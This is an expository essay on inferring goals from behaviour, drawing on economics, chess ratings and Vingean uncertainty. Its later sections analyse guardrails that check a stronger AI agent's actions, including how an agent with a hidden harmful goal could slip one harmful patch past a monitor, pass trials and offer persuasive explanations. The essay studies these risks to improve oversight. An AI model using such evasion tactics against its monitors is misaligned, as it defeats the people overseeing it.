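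Knowledge of that kind can even make irrationality useful to an observer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of what lies beyond it, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can infer where that reward is.

Learning a planner works best when the goal is already known for some tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to train a network that infers rewards directly from behaviour. This seems sound for a task like finding the exit of a maze for a prize, but it still assumes that the participants wanted the prize and that their biases in the maze resemble their biases in other situations.

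Asking the commuter what she wants doesn't settle the question, because her answer is another action, and the indifferent planner can produce it along with everything else she says. Speech helps only if we assume something about how it relates to what she wants. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) makes a modest assumption, that people's answers, even if biased, reflect the same hidden traits as their real choices. If the answers and choices come from different datasets, the method generally gives a range instead of a single estimate. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows precisely why some such assumption is needed. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, any method based on the records alone is wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the records are. Reliable declarations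 or experiments can tell the two worlds apart.

Brain data could add information that behaviour lacks, since two combinations of goals and rationality can produce the same behaviour through different internal processes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money and trust her cards, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and infer from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read her program, we might be able to tell which she has. In the first case, the program might compute her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it is above one half. In the second, it might compute that chance from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it is below one half.

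That would settle the matter, as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" really does represent the chance of winning. Signals in a brain have no labels, so one that grows stronger when the commuter sees a salad could be desire or dread. If we decide it's desire because she then reaches for the salad, we have assumed that people tend to reach for what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because they define what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. They think the problem may be solvable. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. A few of these, such as that regret is usually a sign of a mistake, might be enough to infer the rest from data.

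### What does a goal variable refer to?

Many of these difficulties look different if "she wants salad" describes a pattern in her behaviour. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing them point by point. His example is a picture of black bars covered in random specks, which one can describe as bars plus a list of exceptions. Two observers may divide pattern from noise differently and both predict well. Dennett accepted that the same could happen with beliefs and desires, and that no deeper fact would then show which observer was right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that several attributions of belief may predict an AI system equally well, and that there may be no fact about which is correct. We can presume that a dog wants unattended food and infer what it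 believes from its behaviour, but we are often unsure both what an AI system wants and what it believes.

On Dennett's view, a pair and its reversal describe one pattern in two notations, much as physicists could have called the electron's charge positive. His intentional stance also determines which notation to use, because it starts from what a rational agent in her position ought to want. That is a normative assumption, though Dennett would say nothing counts as a desire without it. The assumption is enough for predicting what she will do, but an assistant choosing her lunch needs more, because whether cake would please her doesn't seem to be a matter of notation.

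If a goal is instead a state inside the agent, a cognitive simulation has an advantage, because it can represent how she compares the two dishes and what she feels afterwards. But the simulation may not have a part that corresponds to "goal", so someone still has to decide which of its states count as wanting. Adding detail gives more evidence about the boundary between goals and rationality, but doesn't determine where it lies.

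The Scientist AI's theories can use ordinary language, which brings in conventions about the word "want". In Bengio and colleagues' design, "she wants to eat healthily" would be an unobserved variable whose probability can only be inferred. They require the broader pattern of evidence, not the wording alone, to determine what such a variable means. For "want", that evidence includes many records of people explaining one another's behaviour, and nobody says that people want something when they reliably do the opposite. A world model that learns this usage to predict what people say also acquires many of their normative assumptions. It can then give the reversed pair a low probability as an account of what she wants, even though the pair predicts her lunches perfectly.

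The way people ordinarily use words like "want" gives less guidance where they disagree about what counts as a mistake, and a careful Predictor should keep its probability spread across the competing interpretations in those cases. Ordinary usage helps even less with unfamiliar agents. When GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs, it may have wanted keys a little or planned slightly badly. Both descriptions fit the 17% equally well, and ordinary usage gives little basis for choosing between them.

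## Which kind of model holds up in new situations and counterfactuals?

Models that predict a person's behavior equally well on ordinary days can make very different predictions once something changes. Suppose a driver can get home from work by a bridge in 20 minutes, a tunnel in 25 or a ring road in 40. She usually takes the bridge, but one evening the city closes it.

Suppose a driver knows that the bridge she usually takes home is closed. A device model, such as a table of her past turns, predicts that she will head for the bridge anyway. A coarse model, in which she wants to get home quickly and knows the roads, predicts that she will take the tunnel, even if she has never used it. A cognitive simulation may also predict the tunnel, along with mistakes typical of her. For example, she might turn towards the bridge out of habit, remember the closure at the second traffic light, and then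 miss the tunnel entrance because she is in the wrong lane. The simulation gets those mistakes right only if it contains the right mechanism for producing them. If it has only learned to reproduce her usual drive, it may predict that she will take the bridge, as the table does.

### The Lucas critique

Economists encountered this problem in the models that governments used to plan policy. The models consisted of equations for spending, investment and prices, with coefficients estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed the policy variables and left the coefficients unchanged. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this was a mistake. The coefficients summarise the decisions of people and firms, and those decisions depend partly on what people and firms expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes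 the decisions and therefore the coefficients.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new machinery. Say a machine costs 100. With his percentages, it loses 15% of its value each year, and the firm could earn 14% on its money elsewhere. Using the machine for a year then costs 114 − 85 = 29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the purchase price to 90, but it also lowers the value of used machines by 10%, so a year's use costs 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1. If the credit will be gone next year, the firm buys at 90 and the used machine is worth the full 85, so a year's use costs 102.6 − 85 = 17.6.

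| What firms expect | Cost when there is no credit | Cost when there is a credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once granted, the credit is permanent | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| The credit lasts one year and returns after five on average | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| The credit comes and goes every other year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of machinery firms want rises in proportion to the difference. An occasional credit therefore has about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one, and an alternating credit about 7 times. The standard estimates treated every credit as permanent, even though using one against a recession relies on firms expecting it to end. The firm's goal and costs are the same in all three rows, but its response to a credit changes, so a model that contains only the response can't be carried over from one row to another.

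Lucas applied the same reasoning to inflation. Sellers produce more when the relative price of their goods rises, but each seller sees only the price in one market. When inflation rises unexpectedly, sellers mistake part of it for a rise in their own relative price and produce more. Past data will show a stable link between inflation and output. If the government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and output returns to normal.

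Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors, which let them keep up with gradual changes in behaviour. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, a world model's low log loss on past data is no evidence that it can predict those effects.

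### When are habits the fixed part?

Lucas's critique is strongest when people know about a change and have had time to respond. He expected most adaptation to be slow and saw no way to forecast how people would respond to a policy designed to fool them.

On the first evening, a driver who hasn't heard about the closure goes to the bridge, so the table of past turns predicts her route correctly until she reaches the barrier. If the bridge stays closed for a month, she will probably learn the tunnel route, and the goal-based prediction is then better. A small change, such as roadworks that make the bridge one minute slower than the tunnel, may never affect her route, because she doesn't notice it or doesn't think a minute is worth the trouble. Over several years even her goal may change, for instance if she moves house. A world model therefore has to estimate how quickly her knowledge of the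 roads, her habits and her goal change, which takes a few more bits than storing the goal alone.

### Forecasting a subsidy before anyone receives it

A demanding test of a goal-based model is forecasting the effects of a policy that doesn't appear in its data. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) uses a simple case to show why such forecasts can work. Suppose a mother can earn 500 a month and has 100 of other income, and the government plans to pay 200 to mothers who don't work. Under the plan, she will have 600 if she works and 300 if she doesn't. A mother with 300 of other income and a wage of 300 already faces that choice without the plan. In general, a mother with other income y and wage w who is offered a benefit b for not working faces the same choice as a mother with no benefit, other income y + b and wage w − b.

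If mothers care only about income and free time, and the two groups have similar tastes, researchers can forecast the effect of the benefit from what the second group already does. They can use the assumption about goals to identify comparable past cases, without knowing how much anyone values free time. This method fails if the new option has a feature that no earlier option had. For example, some mothers may be ashamed to claim welfare, and data from before the benefit existed can't show how much that matters to them.

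In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) had tested a richer model of this kind on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families when their children attended school. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. The average payment was about $55 a month, around a quarter of family income. In the model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each of their children goes to school, works or stays at home. They value consumption, their children's schooling and having children at home.

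Todd and Wolpin estimated the model only on families who had not received any payments. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, and children's wages varied between these families, although school attendance itself had no price that varied. Todd and Wolpin used the variation in wages to estimate how parents respond to the cost of schooling.

For children aged 12 to 15, the model's forecast of attendance under the programme was within one percentage point of the actual rate for both girls and boys. The programme's effect is harder to predict, because most of these children would have attended anyway. For girls in the programme villages, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3, depending on the method. For boys, the predicted increase was about as large, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly not statistically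 different from zero.

The model's predictions were least accurate for children who were behind in school and had finished sixth grade, the last year of primary school. It overestimated their attendance under the programme by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys. Perhaps going back to school after dropping out is harder than the model assumes. However, these groups were small, and the study covered only landless households. When Todd and Wolpin included families with land, the experimental effect for boys was about as large as for girls, so the model's error for boys may partly reflect the sample. The published article, Wolpin and Todd (2006), *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, uses the same test.

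The model can also predict the effects of payment schemes that the experiment did not test, since every eligible family was offered the same payments. It predicts that stopping payments for grades three to five would remove about 30% of the programme's gain in schooling, even though nearly all children attend those grades anyway, because money for a younger child lets an older one stay in school instead of working. It also predicts that moving the money to the higher grades would raise the original gain by about a quarter at the same cost. According to the 2023 review, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago also found a large benefit from moving the money, using a quite different model. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than an experiment, but a table of how families responded to the original payments could not have predicted the effects of these changes at all.

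Goal-based models don't always beat statistical ones in such tests. Todd and Wolpin describe a firm that offered its older workers a bonus to retire in 1982. A goal-based model fitted to earlier data forecast the departures better than a purely statistical model. When Wolpin and a colleague forecast young men's later careers, a goal-based model was better for white-collar jobs and a statistical one was better for blue-collar jobs.

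### New people and new lotteries

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods on data from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. Participants had stated the guaranteed sum they considered as good as a given lottery. The economic models were expected utility and a version of prospect theory with up to four adjustable numbers. One of the machine-learning methods was the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

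When trained and tested on the same group, both flexible methods slightly beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's. The researchers then trained each method on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the second group. A score of 1 means the transferred method did as well as the best method fitted directly. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often transferred well, but its worst scores were much higher than prospect theory's.

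The economic models were better than the flexible methods at handling new lotteries, but not at handling new people. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at 30 groups from different countries who had considered almost the same 27 lotteries, all the methods had nearly the same transfer error. If the flexible methods had learned quirks of the people they were trained on, they would probably have had larger errors than the economic models here.

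Their small example shows why. Suppose the only training data point is that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. An expected utility model can fit this by assigning x dollars a utility of about x^0.58, and a decision tree can fit it by always predicting $3. If the lottery changes to a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, which people value at $11, the expected utility model predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

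In the real data, the gap was widest after training on groups whose lotteries all had the same prizes. Andrews and colleagues' best simple rule for predicting the gap estimated the random forest's error at 5.47 times prospect theory's in those cases and 1.43 times in the others. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap. A world model trained on descriptions of a huge variety of choices should therefore need the goal-based structure less often, but it would still have no data from a policy or technology that nobody has tried.

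### Language models as simulated participants

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate people in experiments, including experiments nobody has run yet. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), language models received a description of a person, the text participants saw and the experimental condition. Their ratings reproduced several patterns in how people update their beliefs. But the models differed in how strongly they responded to the treatment and how much the response depended on demographic traits. The paper concludes that getting the direction of an effect right isn't enough, and researchers still need human data to estimate its size.

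*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states a related problem in its title. Suppose 40% of people save for retirement without a reminder and 50% do with one. If half of them get a reminder, 45% save overall. A simulation in which 45% save with or without a reminder matches that average but shows no effect from the reminder.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) raises the question of what we can conclude when a simulation does get an effect right. The language model may have been trained on the published results, or its simulated people may respond to the wording of the reminder while real people respond to being reminded. Neither kind of match would help much in predicting the effect of the next intervention.

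### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will try to go left.

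Interventions can also show which outcome the mouse cares about for its own sake. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse knows this. If the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned such tests into an algorithm and proved that it correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system under certain assumptions. One assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change they know about, so the algorithm could misclassify a driver who sticks with a slower route out of habit.

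The mouse adapts only if it knows about the change, for instance from repeated trials. If the experimenters move the cheese just once without warning, its choice stays the same. Whether something is an agent also depends on what is counted as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this definition. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. A trained policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent either, but the training process that produced it is.

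Kenton and colleagues criticise the compression approach of Orseau and colleagues because it is based only on what a system actually does, so it could classify a rock as an agent. Their own test requires the ability to intervene, so a world model that learns from records has to rely on changes that people have already made, such as road closures, price rises and randomised experiments.

### Changing the goal, the belief or the option

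Suppose two drivers take the bridge every day, one because it is fast and the other because she likes the view. Their past behaviour is identical, but if the bridge becomes slow, only the first driver switches. To predict this, a model has to represent each driver's goal. It also needs a separate variable for beliefs. One driver may not use the tunnel because she has never heard of it, and another because she dislikes it. Telling them both about the tunnel changes only the first one's behaviour. Finally, the model has to represent the available options, since a driver who stays out of the tunnel only because she lacks the required pass will start using it if she is given one.

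The logit rule has a place for each of these variables if we write out how good an option is:

P(a) ∝ exp(β Σ b(o | a) u(o)), for each option a in A

Here u(o) is how much the driver values outcome o, b(o | a) is how likely she thinks that outcome is if she chooses a, and A is the set of options. To answer a "what if" question, the model changes one of these and keeps the rest. Say she values each minute equally and β is 0.2 per minute:

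| Change | Bridge | Tunnel | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Option: the bridge is closed and she knows it | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| Belief: the radio wrongly reports a 12-minute delay on the bridge | 19% | 77% | 4% |
| Goal: she wants to visit a shop on the ring road, which is worth 25 minutes to her | 24% | 9% | 67% |

A complete model also needs a rule for how events change her beliefs. Without that rule, the model can't distinguish a closure she has heard about from one she hasn't.

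The difficulty of separating goals from rationality matters more when predicting what an agent would do with a different goal than when predicting how it would respond to new options. Suppose one driver wants to get home, and another wants to stay out but always does the opposite of what she wants. If the bridge closes, both take the tunnel home. But if we give both the goal of visiting the shop, only the first driver goes there. A model that mistakes the first driver for the second would therefore predict the tunnel correctly but get the shop wrong.

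We can use a cognitive simulation to answer the same questions if we can find the states that represent the goal, the beliefs and the options. We can also use it to answer questions that the formula has no variables for, such as what happens if she is tired or the detour sign is hard to read.

### How each kind of model fails

Coarse models tend to predict too much adaptation, because they usually assume that people notice a change, work out the best response and can switch without expense or difficulty. PROGRESA's effect on boys in landless families is one example. Another comes from the 1970s, when several American experiments tested income guarantees and wage subsidies. According to Todd and Wolpin's 2023 review, estimates from non-experimental data implied that working hours respond somewhat more to taxes than the experiments showed, although the experiments had design problems.

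A coarse model's predictions can also shift after a change that should make no difference. If the city divides the tunnel traffic between two identical tubes, the logit rule treats them as two options, and the predicted share for the bridge drops from 72% to 57%. A modeller can prevent this by grouping similar options, but has to know which ones the driver regards as similar.

A model can easily leave out how other people respond. When the bridge closes, other drivers head for the tunnel too, and the ring road may become the faster route. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that their PROGRESA model leaves out a similar response. As children leave work for school, employers may have to pay the remaining child workers more, which would draw some children back to work.

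Detailed models more often fail because they rely on a correlation that later stops holding. A network trained on thousands of the driver's trips might learn that she takes the tunnel whenever a particular red car is in front of her. The car belongs to a neighbour who drives only when there is a football match near the bridge, so the correlation improves predictions until the neighbour sells the car. A model with only her goal, her beliefs and the traffic would not use this correlation. Centaur's reliance on people's earlier answers may be a similar weakness, because the patterns in those answers could change when an experimenter changes the payoffs.

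More data from the same routine doesn't reveal this kind of error, because the correlation keeps holding. Data from a day when the red car appears without a football match would reveal it, but if such days are rare, a simulation can predict the driver's route very accurately and still be wrong about why she changes it.

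## How can a predictor forecast an agent smarter than itself?

To predict that the driver would take the tunnel, the world model first had to work out that the tunnel was her best route. It can't do that for an agent that finds better options than the model can. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling Vinge that "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, explains that an author would have to be as smart as such a character to know how the character would really think.

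If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. A weaker player therefore can't predict every move, but can still predict who will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that the stronger we think the program is, the less sure we are of its exact moves and the more sure we are of the result.

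### Forecasting the result but not the moves

Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 700 | 0.98 |

Suppose a predictor much weaker than the favourite can narrow each of the favourite's moves to six equally likely candidates. Its log loss is 2.6 bits per move, or 103 bits over 40 moves, and its chance of predicting all 40 correctly is about 1 in 10^31. But if the rating gap between the players is 700 points and we ignore draws, it can forecast the winner with an expected loss of 0.14 bits.

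This forecast uses the favourite's goal, the two players' ratings and the rules of the game, but nothing about how the favourite thinks. A rating takes about 12 bits to write down, and a predictor can learn it from past results without understanding the moves.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, yet he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

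### Why a surprising move is not a mistake

An observer who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still assign probabilities to them. Arbital imagines a second player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either player's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while an unlikely move by Deep Blue probably means it has found something the observer missed.

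A world model could easily forecast RandomBlue's game instead of Deep Blue's. This happens if it samples Deep Blue's moves one at a time from its own probabilities. Suppose one of the six candidate moves is always a losing blunder, but the predictor can't distinguish it from the others. RandomBlue then has a (5/6)^40, or 0.07%, chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder.

The logit rule has the same ambiguity. Its randomness usually stands for the agent's mistakes, but it can also stand for advantages that the agent knows about and the predictor doesn't. Suppose six moves look equally good to the predictor and β = 1. Each move then has a probability of one sixth on either reading. If the randomness is error, the chosen move is worth, on average, what the predictor estimated. If it comes from hidden advantages, the agent is choosing the best of six moves, and under the distribution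 that yields the logit rule, its choice is worth on average ln 6 ≈ 1.79 units more than the predictor estimated. The predictor can learn which reading is right from the results of a few games, but not from the moves alone.

### Agents as goals without separate beliefs

Abram Demski's *Vingean Agency* describes the extreme case. Alice knows everything Bob knows and possibly more, and Bob expects her actions to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He can narrow down what she will do only by asking what would be good or bad for her goals.

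Bob hardly needs to model her beliefs separately, because he has no reason to think she is mistaken about anything. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. His coarse model of her can then be even shorter than usual, because it needs only her goal and skill level and can use his own beliefs in place of hers.

A reader of Demski's post objected that another agent's beliefs can differ predictably from the predictor's, because the predictor may have seen evidence the agent hasn't. If Bob moved the cheese this morning while Alice was out, he should expect her to look where it was before, however clever she is. A predictor can leave the agent's beliefs out of its model only when the agent has access to everything the predictor knows.

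Financial markets are the most familiar example of something like Alice. An investor may be sure that some share prices are wrong but have no reliable way to tell which are too high and which are too low. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to an observer, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. This means the observer can't predict which way the agent's estimates will be off, or think of a plan that would serve the agent's goals better than what the agent does.

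We can check a forecast of a smarter agent's action by looking for a better way to achieve the agent's goal. Suppose somebody predicts that a very capable AI, told to maximise a factory's output, will add a night shift, but we can see that a new machine would raise output more. The prediction is then probably wrong. We can expect the AI to raise output at least as much as the machine would, but we can't conclude that it will buy the machine, since it may have found something better still.

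The comparison with markets is limited, because markets set prices and don't choose plans. Nobody knows how to get a stock market to design a nuclear power station. Companies do choose plans, but they aren't efficient in this sense. Arbital points out that a company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had recognised the mistake for years but had no way to profit from correcting it. An ordinary chess player, however, should treat a modern chess program as efficient in its choice of moves.

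### Simulation and extra computing time

An accurate cognitive simulation of Deep Blue would reproduce the steps that lead to its moves, and therefore the moves themselves, so whoever ran it could play at Deep Blue's level. A predictor that plays worse than Deep Blue can't be running such a simulation. It can only simulate a weaker player in great detail. That simulated player would lose games that Deep Blue wins, so the simulation would predict results less accurately than a forecast based on 12 bits of rating.

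This obstacle doesn't arise when the predictor is stronger than the agent, as Maia-2's predictions of novices' blunders showed. A weaker predictor can also get many of a stronger player's moves right, such as obvious recaptures, but it will tend to miss the moves that make the player stronger.

Extra computing time can let a predictor forecast the exact moves of an agent smarter than itself. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out its computations on paper. That is true in principle, but a person with a copy of the program and enough time to run it by hand would no longer be the weaker player. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so reproducing three minutes of its search at a minute per position would take nearly 70,000 years.

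Extra time helps a predictor most when the agent's advantage is speed. A chess engine that has a minute for each move can run the one-second version of itself and see which move it picks. Arbital mentions the novelist Larry Niven's remark that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Extra time helps less when the predictor lacks the agent's program or knowledge, because it then has to discover what the agent already knows. As Bob catches up with Alice in knowledge and computing, the kind of agency Demski describes disappears, and he can predict her actions directly, as Dennett's Martians could with people.

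### When the forecast fails

A forecast of who will win depends heavily on getting the favourite's goal right. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the favourite wants to lose, perhaps to encourage a young opponent. With a 700-point rating advantage, the favourite's expected score then falls from 0.98 to 0.93. Doubling the advantage to 1,400 points raises the score only to 0.95, because extra skill doesn't make the favourite any less likely to lose on purpose. When we have to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, uncertainty about the goal can easily matter more than uncertainty about its skill.

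A predictor can make some forecasts about an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Similarly, a predictor might expect a capable agent to acquire money or computing resources because these are useful for most goals.

Uneven ability causes a different problem. A chess rating covers only chess, but a real-world plan may need several skills. If an agent has a 98% chance of success at each of four steps and a 30% chance at the fifth, the plan succeeds 28% of the time. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI systems were superhuman in some domains, such as Go, and lacking in others. A commenter on Arbital doubts that "smarter in every way" is the important threshold, since a system can be valuable or dangerous well before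 that point.

The agent may also have options that the predictor doesn't know exist. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They wouldn't recognise it as a solution because they don't know the physics behind it. If they trusted the designer, they could still correctly predict that the house would get cooler, but not that the machine might leak refrigerant. Unknown options therefore make forecasts of side effects, where many harms occur, less reliable than forecasts of whether the agent will reach its goal.

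The rules of a game limit how much a smarter player can surprise us. A novice can't imagine every move a chess program might play but knows that it won't knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, people can already play perfectly, so a smarter player can't find better moves. Yudkowsky adds that even an agent less capable than us can surprise us, because it may search among strategies that we find hard to think about.

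When opponents are equally matched, knowing their goals and skills doesn't help predict the winner. The Elo formula gives each an expected score of 0.5, whether they are two beginners or two programs far beyond any human. A Predictor could assign a very high probability to two rival trading systems each trying to profit at the other's expense, and still be unable to predict which will succeed.

### Judging a stronger agent's proposed action

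A guardrail, a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, has one advantage over somebody forecasting a chess game. The agent has to submit its action and wait, so the guardrail needs to predict only what the action will cause. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. A Scientist AI Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and other software compares these estimates with preset thresholds. Bengio and colleagues (2026) specify a version that withholds an action if it raises the log-odds of harm too far above what they would be had the system done nothing.

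Harm is easiest to forecast when the danger is visible in the request. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, and the system withholds it. Harm is harder to forecast when a stronger agent writes a harmful patch, because it might look like any other patch.

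Suppose such an agent will submit 1,000 patches over a year. The Predictor assigns a 5% chance that the agent has a harmful goal, and a 98% chance that it achieves the goal if so. The probability of disaster is therefore 4.9%, which should be enough to stop most people from running the agent. But if the harm would come through a single patch and all 1,000 look equally innocent, each has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the harmful one. Blocking one patch lowers the total only from 4.9% to 4.895%, even if the agent doesn't try again with another. A per-patch risk threshold that allows ordinary patches would therefore allow all 1,000.

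The outcome forecast can therefore show that the agent is too dangerous to run, but not which of its patches to block. Similarly, under Vinge's Principle as Arbital applies it, an AI that builds a more intelligent successor has to approve or reject the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

To judge patches one at a time, the Predictor has to understand them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues required a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so that the agent can't easily get around it. They proposed adapting existing language models in the short term, and they want to eventually train a full Scientist AI from scratch. Wiblin notes in an introduction to an interview with Bengio that this would be expensive at full scale.

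Matching the agent's ability may still not be enough. If we treated the guardrail and the agent as chess opponents, equal strength would give the guardrail a score of 0.5, and it would need a 700-point Elo lead to reach 0.98. Unlike a chess player, the guardrail can take longer over each patch and reject anything it can't follow, but the agent may need only one success. If the guardrail catches 99% of harmful patches and the agent submits 100 of them, the chance of catching them all is 37%. The odds are much better if someone shuts the agent down after the first catch. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled trusted systems overseeing stronger ones and estimated success rates of 9.4% to 51.7% across four games at a general gap of 400 Elo points.

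More computing time should help the Predictor judge actions it couldn't have thought of itself. Bengio and colleagues compare this to assessing a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify more confidence than a direct guess. Similarly, the 11th-century homeowner could have judged the air conditioner after hearing an explanation or trying it out. But a stronger agent might write a patch that behaves well in every trial and does damage only later. It could also choose explanations because they are convincing.

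Bengio and colleagues also proposed putting a confidence interval around the estimated harm and using a stricter threshold when limited computation makes the estimate uncertain. If the estimate for an obscure patch is 0.005% but the interval extends to 2%, the system could use the 2% figure and block the patch. This would make the guardrail considerably safer, provided the Predictor can detect when its estimates are unreliable. It would also restrict the agent to patches that the Predictor can assess with enough confidence, losing some of the benefit of using a stronger agent. *AI Safety* recommends adding other, partly independent controls, which might catch a patch that the Predictor misjudges.

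Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that it was unclear whether a guardrail could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals. They suspected that stronger guarantees would require constraints on how the agent is built. Their 2026 safety argument covers harm from hidden goals in the Predictor, but explicitly excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. One such mistake would be approving a harmful patch because it was too complicated to follow.

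## Does predicting an agent require running an optimiser?

To judge a complicated patch, a Predictor may have to infer the plan that the patch belongs to, and so do some of the agent's planning itself. Predicting much simpler agents can also require planning, because the logit rule takes the values of their actions as given. When an action brings a benefit only after several more actions, its value depends on what the agent does next, and the usual way to find that out is to search for the best plan.

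### Value iteration in a corridor

Suppose a mouse is in a corridor of four cells, with cheese in cell 4. It can step left or right, every step costs it 1, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it was. The value V of a cell is the best total the mouse can get from there. Value iteration, a standard planning method, sets all the values to 0 and then repeatedly applies

V(s) = max over a of [−1 + V(next cell)]

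to every cell except the one with the cheese, whose value stays at 0.

| Sweep | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (cheese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A fourth sweep changes nothing, so these values are final. In cell 2, stepping right is worth −1 + V(3) = −2 and stepping left is worth −1 + V(1) = −4. With β = 1, the logit rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, that the mouse steps right. The "max" in the formula is an optimisation step, so the predictor finds the best route to the cheese before it predicts the behaviour of a mouse that makes mistakes.

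If the cheese's location is unknown, the predictor has to repeat the calculation for each place the cheese might be. Researchers call this inverse planning. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 4, and the mouse steps right from cell 2. If the cheese is in cell 1, the values are mirrored and a step right has a probability of only 0.12. Bayes' rule gives cell 4 a probability of 0.88, and a second step right raises it to 0.98. Each goal takes four sweeps of six sums, so the two goals take 48 sums. The total grows with the size of the maze and the number of goals.

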